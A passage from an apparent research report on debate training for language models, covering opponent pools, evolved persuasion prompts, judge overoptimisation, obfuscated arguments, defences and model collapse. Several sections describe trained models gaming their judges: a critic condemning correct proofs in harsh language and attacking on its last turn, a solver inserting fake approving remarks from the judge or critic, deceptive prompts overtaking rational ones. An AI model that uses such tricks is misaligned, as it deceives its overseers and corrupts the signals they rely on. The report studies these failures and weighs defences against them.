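Nearly all of the overall gain came from separating the two roles. Going from one pair to four added only 0.1 points. The students from four pairs did much better than the single student on one programming test, LiveCodeBench (27.4% versus 17.3%), but slightly worse on the other two. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also attribute the gain mainly to separating the roles.

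The larger population also used more compute. Each adapter received as much training as the single-adapter baseline, so the eight adapters together made eight times as many attempts and updates. Training took only 1.31 times as long because they shared one base model. With the same total compute, the single adapter could have trained for eight times as many steps, although this might not have helped once it had settled on easy problems.

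Debaters don't usually write their own questions, so they couldn't make their task easier the way the single adapter did. The more relevant lesson may be that a developer should try training the two sides of a debate as separate adapters before building a large pool. The models in the populations were also all training at the same time, so the experiments didn't test whether stored checkpoints are useful opponents.

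### A population of debate prompts

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used a population of prompts in debate itself. All the debaters had the same model weights, but each received different instructions on how to argue. The 35 starting prompts were divided equally among seven styles, including rationality, emotional appeal, authority and deception. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge couldn't read the stories they were about.

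In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in a tournament. Every match had four debates, so that each prompt defended both answers and spoke both first and second. The researchers then removed the lower-rated half of each style and had a language model write replacements based on the survivors. Prompts competed for survival only within their own style, which kept the population varied even when one style was winning. In a seventh style, "inept persuasion", the researchers kept the worst prompts instead, as a check on the method.

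Prompts evolved through this selection did better than prompts written without competition. For the comparison, Reedi and colleagues had a model write the same number of new prompts from the original examples. Leaving out the inept style, the evolved prompts had an average Elo rating of 544, against 412 for the others, which predicts that an evolved prompt would beat one of the others about 68% of the time. The evolved prompts were also more varied. However, only the evolved prompts went through any selection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of changing opponents. Testing whether the changing population mattered would require a third set of prompts, evolved against a fixed opponent.

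Their main question, though, was whether to select prompts for persuading the judge or for helping it find the truth. To select for truth, they rated pairs of opposing prompts by how often the judge picked the correct answer, adjusting for each question's difficulty. They then measured how much the judge's accuracy dropped between the questions used for selection and new ones. Selecting for persuasion gave a smaller drop in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions.

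The largest advantage, 13.94 percentage points, came from the smallest model and just three questions. With 100 questions, the same model's advantage was only 0.6 points. A small drop is also limited evidence, because selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers and so has no direct way to over-fit to them. Prompts that selection had not improved would show no drop either. Accuracy on new questions is more informative, and there the persuasive prompts often matched or exceeded the truth-selected ones.

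In one run, a prompt's Elo rating correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. This suggests better persuaders left the judge better informed, but the calculation included the inept prompts, so part of the correlation may only show that incoherent arguments both lose debates and confuse judges. In another run, the deceptive prompts overtook the rational ones in the last two generations. A varied population keeps whatever wins, including styles a developer wouldn't want a debater to learn.

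### The missing comparison

There is fairly good evidence that an opponent helps in debate. The proposers in Arcadia Alignment's experiments often became more accurate when they faced a critic, and so did the solvers that Kenton and colleagues trained. There is no comparable evidence that the opponent has to change, and none that past checkpoints are better opponents than the current model. The evidence for a changing opponent comes from games and programming, and even there a single well-matched opponent accounts for much of the benefit.

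An experiment could settle this by training the same supervised debater under all four conditions, with the same questions, frozen judge and total compute. The debate procedure described earlier runs 32,000 debates per round, 64 for each of 500 questions, to choose speeches. The table shows how a developer might adapt it.

| Condition | Opponents in training | Adjustment for equal compute |
|---|---|---|
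| No opponent | None | Sample more speeches per question |
| Fixed opponent | The supervised debater, with instructions to rebut | Play every speech twice |
| Current self | A copy updated after each round | Play every speech twice |
| Opponent pool | The current copy and one past checkpoint | Use about 470 questions instead of 500 |

Every speech is played twice in training against the fixed opponent or the current self, so both methods benefit from averaging as much as pool training does with its two opponents. Pool training uses fewer questions because measuring the win rates against 20 checkpoints takes another 2,000 debates per round.

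After training, each debater would face opponents that none of the debaters had trained against, such as models from other companies. The researchers would also train a new opponent to beat each debater, with the same small training budget for each. They would report the lowest win rate as well as the average, because AlphaStar's pool mostly improved the lowest. They would also measure the judge's accuracy and repeat the judging with a model from a different family, to catch debaters that win by misleading the judge.

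An experiment needs about 1,600 independent debates per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in win rate between two conditions. Training runs also vary by chance, and adding debates doesn't reduce that variation. If runs under the same condition differed with a standard deviation of three points, then with five runs per condition, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of 1.9 points. That is small enough to distinguish a five-point gap from chance, but not a two-point gap.

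Training would need to continue until the debater had clearly learned to beat the fixed opponent, since a changing opponent adds little before then. A fifth condition could separate the effect of a changing opponent from that of a stronger one by using another frozen opponent, the final debater from an earlier self-play run. If training against it worked as well as self-play, developers could use one strong opponent instead of a pool.

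## What happens when the debater learns to fool the judge?

Whichever opponent a developer chooses, the judge usually stays the same throughout training, so the debater can learn the judge's weaknesses too. Suppose a model judge scores speeches slightly too high when they end with "as the text makes clear". Selection keeps more of those speeches, and after fine-tuning the debater ends more of its speeches that way, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Because the judge doesn't change, it repeats the mistake in every round. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer instead of doing the task better.

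### How much selection is too much?

The damage depends on how hard the developer selects, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They worked with reward models, which read a single response and return a score. Human ratings are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion weights stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and most of these labels went into training smaller reward models, the proxies. The researchers then selected responses by a proxy's score and watched what happened to the gold score. For best-of-N, they found that

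R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where R is the gain in the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant a sets how quickly selection helps at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors take over.

The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or to choosing the best of about 147 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4.

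Few developers would sample 147 speeches at a time, but expert iteration can reach the same effective N over several rounds, since each round of best-of-4 ideally multiplies it by four.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent N | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2.71 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 3.18 | 0.65 |

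After eight rounds, the debater in this example is about as good as it was after one, although its score from the judge is higher than ever. The last row is near the limit of what has been tested, because Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the downturn by itself. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Selecting for high scores then brings half the apparent improvement, but it doesn't make responses worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses that differ from the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy keeps rewarding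 extra length after it stops helping.

With reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b·ln d), and both improving the model and spoiling it took a larger KL divergence. Penalizing the KL divergence affected the gold score in the same way as stopping earlier, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. They also didn't expect that their models could manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

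This early result came from GPT-3 models, and later studies have tested how widely it applies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

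Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the peak, the best achievable gain, grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion weights. The rule accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. By this rule, squaring the number of comparisons raises the peak by only about 41%. It also doubles the KL divergence a developer can safely allow, which grows with log M.

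These curves can't predict where a debate run would peak, because a debate judge is usually a capable language model before anyone trains it to judge, and it reads an opponent's objections as well as the speech. The opponent could warn the judge about a trick or use one itself.

### A critic that learned to bully the judge

In 2026, a team in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, trained a proposer and a critic on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics questions. They used the asymmetric format, which they call propose–critique–decide. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and the judge was either another copy of Qwen or Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker. In these runs, solutions improved even though the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

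The team compared four kinds of training. In "consultancy", the judge read only the proposer's solution, and in this study the proposer chose which answer to give. In a two-turn debate, the judge also read a critique. In a four-turn debate, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied again. The fourth kind of training had no judge and rewarded the proposer for getting the right answer. The team expected consultancy to do worst and training without a judge to do best. Each training step used 512 debates, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

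The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy under both forms of debate fell between the results for consultancy and for training on correct answers, as the team had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four conditions were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

Meanwhile, in the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly and by less. The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof whether or not it was. In the four-turn format, the critic often began by agreeing that the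 solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving under such a judge, which is possible as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later only 20% and 5%. If half of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 57.5%. But a correct solution still gets an average reward of 0.20, and a wrong one 0.05. Training compares each solution with others for the same problem, so it still favours the correct ones, though the signal is weaker. If the judge accepted 95% of both, training would not favour correct solutions.

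The team blames the design of the game, which rewards the critic only for rejections and gives it the last word. They suggest penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, and having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or whether subtler tricks would keep appearing.

The plots come from a single random seed, and the team makes no claim about which method is better. They put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they did not separately test the effect of a note about seeking the truth in the debaters' prompts. They also had no condition with a fixed critic. The judge's decline appeared with two judges and has an obvious cause, so that finding is probably more reliable than the ranking of the four methods.

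### A critic that kept the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues found that a critic protected the judge and raised the solver's peak accuracy by about two percentage points. They used problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and held out half for testing. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run.

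They measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the correct ones:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

TP counts correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN counts wrong ones it rejects, FP counts wrong ones it accepts, and FN counts correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones is 90% accurate, with an MCC of 0.73. If the solver then learns to get all 75 correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones accepted, accuracy falls only to 80%, but the MCC drops to 0.40. Accuracy stays high because most of the solutions are correct.

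Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily while the solver's reward rose. The solver began writing comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic who could find no mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these impersonations, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

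One of these solutions concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always arrive after lunch and be typed next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The solution also includes remarks attributed to "Bob", the critic's name in the debate runs, who finds the logic sound and calls the problem an "easy win". The judge repeated the reasoning and accepted the answer.

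With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonations did not develop, although the solver still took unjustified shortcuts. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble about the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. Most of the critics were told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. They often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because they were rewarded only for rejections.

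The critic also needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, its criticisms kept growing, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in their experiment, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

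The evidence comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, but the comparison isn't entirely even. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps, which might explain part of the judge's stability. The researchers also report a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The tasks had definite answers, and the judge was a model closely related to the solver, so the result may not carry over to questions of judgement or to human judges.

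Another of their experiments, which repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, helps explain why hacking spreads so easily. A solver rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for a solver rewarded by the judge, probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A debater could therefore learn a trick from just a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

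### Why did the two judges fare so differently?

In both experiments, adding a critic led to better solutions than using a weak judge alone. The results for the judge differed, and several differences between the experiments could explain why.

| | MATS team | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Solutions at the start | Mostly correct | About a third or more wrong |
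| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| What the judge decides | Whether the solution is valid | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Main change in the judge | Rejects more correct solutions | Little change for most of training |

The word limit is the most likely explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic take over in preliminary runs without a limit. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in their main experiment. However, the MATS critic had two turns in the runs where the judge declined most clearly, so it could agree first and attack later.

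The strength of the judge probably mattered too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic invented quotations, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals, much like the MATS critic. The difficulty of the problems may also have contributed. If nine out of ten solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors wins at most a tenth of its debates, so most of its potential reward comes from false accusations.

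The instructions to the judges also differed. Kenton and colleagues told theirs that only the final answer mattered and that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution, so complaining that a solution is "not sufficient as a proof" shouldn't matter. The MATS judge had to decide whether the solution was valid, a standard vague enough for such a complaint to succeed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identified two conditions under which debate helped a judge without any training. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. The MATS experiment seems to have failed the first condition with its Qwen judge, which was nearly perfect to begin with, and the second with its Llama judge. This explanation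 fits the results, but nobody has rerun the experiment with a word limit, harder problems or a more sceptical judge to find out which change matters.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A judge who isn't swayed by capital letters or flattery can still reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater can't find the mistake in the other side's argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could say which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

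A version of one of their examples uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and the large number's square root. Exactly one of these two claims about factors is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which, because a debater who could always tell could narrow the range step by step and find the factor. Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so in their prime-counting game the opponent could always point to the false half.

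The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Checking a few steps doesn't reliably tell the judge which arguments are flawed either. If one step in 200 is false, a judge who checks ten at random finds it only 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust the number example, but they saw no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. They concluded that debate can support only arguments that are short enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

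*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* formalizes the problem that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest debater exponentially long to refute. Its protocol avoids this by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. This gives up much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal, in which a debate could settle a huge argument by examining one small part of it.

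In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep that appeal by changing the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability, not find the flaw. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob wins if neither can locate a flaw.

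Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. In a simplified version of the payoffs, when Alice says Bob's probability is too low, she earns 1 minus that probability if the subclaim is true and loses the probability if it is false. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates allow for one false subclaim, which is enough to leave her conclusion unproven.

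The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some sound arguments. If an argument has a thousand essential steps, he can rate each one 99.9% likely to be true. Alice may know that every step is true, but challenging his rating of any one step earns her only 0.001, too little for a human judgement to detect. An honest prover is therefore guaranteed to win only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. A programmer might meet this standard by running many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test hardly matter. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe way to fail.

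They show that Bob can do this with computation comparable to Alice's. The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The guarantees assume that human judgement settles the last small question correctly, so they don't cover a judge that is swayed by emphatic language. They also concern players who respond almost optimally, and fine-tuning may not produce such players.

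### Which defences hold up?

The best-supported defence is an opponent with an incentive to expose tricks. It slowed hacking in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments it countered over-fitting to the judge on two of the three tasks. Changes that didn't involve an opponent did worse. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions, the solver hacked the judge even faster, and dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

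In their preliminary experiments, frozen critics were no better than no critic, so they concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. This is some direct evidence that the opponent in a debate has to change, but they give no figures, and Arcadia found that even an unoptimised critic helped. An opponent also adds a new risk, because it too is rewarded for convincing the judge.

A judge held out of training can reveal hacking. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the consultants lost much of their advantage before an unfamiliar judge. A developer who checked for this during training could stop when the training judge and the held-out judge began to disagree. But the held-out judge may share the training judge's weaknesses, especially if both come from the same company. Repeatedly using it to choose checkpoints also selects for debaters that fool it, although picking the best of 20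 checkpoints is much weaker selection than thousands of training steps. Developers can also use several judges for the reward. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

Retraining the judge on the debater's latest speeches attacks the problem at its source, since the judge can learn to see through tricks that didn't exist when it was first trained. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the gain rises by

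b·d·ln k.

With a = 1 again, b = 0.25 and d = 4, four stages would raise the gain from 2.6 to about 4. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which they did not test. The extra gain also requires fresh verdicts more reliable than the judge's. A developer can get these on questions with known answers, but on other questions people have to read the debates, and the new tricks may fool them too.

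A penalty for refuted criticism would change the critic's incentives. Suppose a spurious criticism gets a correct solution rejected 60% of the time, and the proposer manages to expose it 30% of the time. If the critic earns 1 for a rejection, the penalty has to exceed 2 before making things up loses more reward than it gains on average. But somebody has to decide whether the proposer has exposed the critic, and if the same weak judge decides, a proposer could learn to discredit sound criticism. The penalty would then deter sound criticism when it is most needed. Another option is to reduce the reward lost by conceding honestly, but when Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic.

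Simultaneous closing statements would remove the advantage of speaking last, but not the reward for unfair criticism. The critic could still praise a solution at first and then denounce it in its closing statement, and the proposer couldn't answer because both would be writing at the same time. The rules would also have to forbid new accusations in closing statements. Giving the proposer the last word helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, although the proposer used it partly to write in capitals and make accusations of its own. Nobody has reported testing simultaneous closings or penalties in this kind of training.

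### Does an opponent pool protect the judge?

A varied pool should help against tricks that an opponent can expose. If one checkpoint has learned to catch misquotations and another to notice skipped steps, a debater that faces both can't rely on either fault. A critic that loses one of these skills would also face old solvers that exploit the gap. But if every member of the pool learned from the same judge, training didn't reward any of them for exposing a trick that still fools the judge after an opponent points it out. Some members will have learned the trick themselves. Prioritised sampling then makes the learner face them more often, and copying the trick may be the easiest way to stop losing.

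Averaging scores over many opponents doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors either. Suppose the variance in scores between speeches comes from true quality (0.03), the judge's consistent bias for or against certain speeches (0.01), and the luck of a particular debate (0.04). Using 20 opponents instead of one reduces the variance due to luck to 0.002 and the total from 0.08 to 0.042. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, best-of-N selection then improves true quality by 38% more per round. It also selects for the judge's bias 38% more strongly, because the judge makes the same error in all 20 debates.

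The rules of StarCraft II decide who wins, so AlphaStar's league had no judge to fool. In debate training, a developer could vary the judge as well as the opponent, for example by randomly picking one of several unrelated judges for each question and using it to score all the speeches compared on that question. A trick that fools only one judge would then work less often. If the developer also retrained the judges, win rates measured with the old judges would no longer be reliable. Measuring them again for a pool of 20 checkpoints would take 19,000 debates (100 for each of the 190 pairings), though the retrained judges could score stored transcripts to avoid generating new speeches.

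## Why can repeated self-training narrow or degrade a model's arguments?

A debater can get worse by training on its own speeches even if it never fools the judge. Keeping only winning speeches can leave it with one way of arguing. Errors can build up when each model learns from text that an earlier model wrote. Two debaters that train together can settle into a shared habit or cycle through the same strategies. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in mathematics, short stories, images and card games, and hardly at all in trained debaters.

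### How keeping winners removes variety

Suppose 60% of a debater's speeches rely on quotations and 40% tell the story as a whole. Quoting wins 55% of its debates and storytelling wins 45%. Out of 100 speeches, 33 quoting speeches and 18 storytelling speeches win, so quoting makes up 65% of the winners. If fine-tuning reproduces that share, each round multiplies the odds of quoting by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. After n rounds, the odds are

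(60/40) × 1.22^n,

which gives quoting a share of 80% after five rounds, 92% after ten and 99% after twenty. Storytelling almost disappears even though it still wins 45% of its debates.

A debater that gives up storytelling for quoting is improving if quoting is better on every question, but it loses something useful if storytelling is better on some. For example, storytelling might win 70% of debates on a fifth of the questions and 39% on the rest, which averages about 45%. A debater that recognises the questions where storytelling works better could learn to use it only there, but one that doesn't will drop the style everywhere.

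The calculation also assumes that the win rates never change, which is reasonable only against a fixed opponent. In self-play, quoters increasingly meet other quoters, and they win only half of those debates. If quoting beats storytelling 55% of the time, its share reaches 81% after ten rounds instead of 92%. Opponents might also get better at answering quotations as they become more common. If each percentage point of share that quoting gains lowers its win rate by half a point and raises storytelling's by the same amount, the two styles win equally often once quoting reaches 70%, and its share can stay there. If the opponents adapt too late, quoting's share overshoots 70% and can then rise and fall repeatedly.

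In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator repeatedly retrained on preferred images produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class in its dataset. Ferbach and colleagues showed theoretically that repeated selection by a fixed reward pushes a model towards producing only the highest-reward outputs, so the average reward reaches its maximum while variety collapses (summarised by Yi, Liu and colleagues in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, 2025).

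Less variety also slows further improvement, because best-of-N selection relies on differences in quality between speeches. Suppose the speeches' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge's scores add random noise of the same size. Choosing the best-scoring of four speeches then improves true quality by 0.073 on average. If the standard deviation of true quality halves while the noise stays the same, the improvement falls to 0.023.

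Li, Zhou and colleagues identified a related problem in self-training, where the gap between good and bad responses shrinks. Their method, team-based self-play, has the current model cooperate and compete with its earlier checkpoints. It also adjusts the weight of each team member and each target response during training. They report better results than existing methods across several base models, but they trained for general alignment, not debate.

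### What happens when models learn from generated text

Arguments can also disappear by chance, even without selection. If an argument appears in one speech out of 1,000 and a round keeps 3,000 speeches at random, there is a 5% chance that none contains it. For an argument that appears in one speech out of 3,000, the chance is 37%. The next model may then never write that argument, so later rounds can't select it.

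Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when models train on earlier models' output. In early collapse, a model loses rare kinds of text. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They attribute the decline to chance losses from finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and training procedures that fit it imperfectly. These errors can compound because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

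Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and had it generate a continuation of every passage. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers also measured perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The first model, trained on real text, scored 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

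Unlike expert iteration, this experiment had no judge to remove bad continuations, and its models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search favours common phrases, so it may have sped up the loss of rare ones.

### Does it help to keep the original data?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) objected that earlier studies mostly replaced the old data in each round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh model for the next round. The models got steadily worse at predicting real stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well or better when the new stories were added to the originals and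 those from all previous rounds.

Their analysis of a simple linear model helps explain the difference. Count the error from the first round as 1. If new data replace the old, each round adds another 1, so the total after ten rounds is 10. If data accumulate, the error that round i introduces is diluted to 1/i². The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ,

which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.64. A training set of the same growing size, but written entirely by the latest model, gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or 2.9 after ten rounds, and this sum grows without limit. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from having more data.

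GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the original data, but not the value of human writing in particular. Even with accumulated data, the error of an image model trained on faces still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues, more pessimistically, that mixing real and generated data doesn't generally solve the problem unless the generated share shrinks towards zero, and that the problem is usually worse in larger models. This disagreement is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error keeps growing from round to round, but a model can avoid that and still learn less from a mixed dataset than from real data.

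As of 2026, researchers still disagree about whether accumulating data prevents model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that careful accumulation can prevent catastrophic collapse, but that generated data still hinder scaling and generalisation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but gives artificial examples in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast when those assumptions fail.

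How much a model narrows also depends on the number of training rounds. In the simplest model, where each round resamples a fixed set of possible outputs, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) shows that the expected time to total collapse, when only one output remains, grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. With thousands of speeches per round, total collapse by chance alone would take thousands of rounds. Rare arguments would disappear much sooner, and selection can remove a common style in ten or twenty rounds, so a debate developer has more reason to worry about narrowing than about total collapse.

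### How selection by a judge changes the outcome

Selection removes variety, but it can also prevent the decline in quality that Shumailov and colleagues observed. Yi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning SmolLM2-135M, another small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its summary scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without selection, they fluctuated around their starting point.

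This selection used human reference summaries, so every round added new human information. A debate judge can also add information, but that information is only as reliable as the judge's decisions. Yi and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, repeated selection draws the trained model towards the verifier's own estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

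In an invented example, the correct value of some quantity is 0, the model's initial answer is −3, and the verifier treats 1 as correct. Each round of training removes 30% of the distance between the model's answer and the verifier's. The answer moves to −1.8, −0.96, −0.37 and then 0.04, which is almost correct, but further rounds move it away from 0 and towards 1. A developer who saw only the first four rounds would see the error shrink each time and have good reason to continue.

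Yi and colleagues found a milder version of this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the images that a second model, the verifier, rated most realistic. With a strong verifier, the generator came close to the quality of one trained on 60,000 real images, but with weak verifiers it plateaued early or declined. Even the strong verifier disproportionately rejected digits that were harder to generate. The researchers therefore selected the top 10% separately for each digit, because otherwise the easy digits would have dominated the training set. The easier answer would dominate in the same way in debate if developers ranked all the speeches together.

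More recent work supports selection as a remedy for poor quality. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data worked much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. But selection doesn't guarantee continued progress. In experiments on mathematics, *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that performance rose and then fell when every round used the same number of samples, even though a reward model filtered the data. Performance improved more smoothly when the number increased each round. But if the number doubles each round, ten rounds take about 100 times as many samples as they would if the number stayed the same.

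### Different words, same reasoning

A developer who tries to preserve variety has to measure it, and word counts can be misleading. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a training method in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. The question writer gets the highest reward when the solver's most common answer appears in half of its attempts. It also receives a penalty for questions that share too many words with others in the same batch.

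During training, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of similar ones from earlier rounds rose from 71% to 84%, even though the falling penalty suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. A question about chickens and rabbits can have the same solution as one about cars and wheels. The penalty also ignored previous rounds, so the question writer could reuse old ideas without losing reward.

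The solver's average score on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6%. Besides repetition, reinforced mistakes may have contributed to the decline, because the solver was trained on its own majority answers with no check on whether they were correct.

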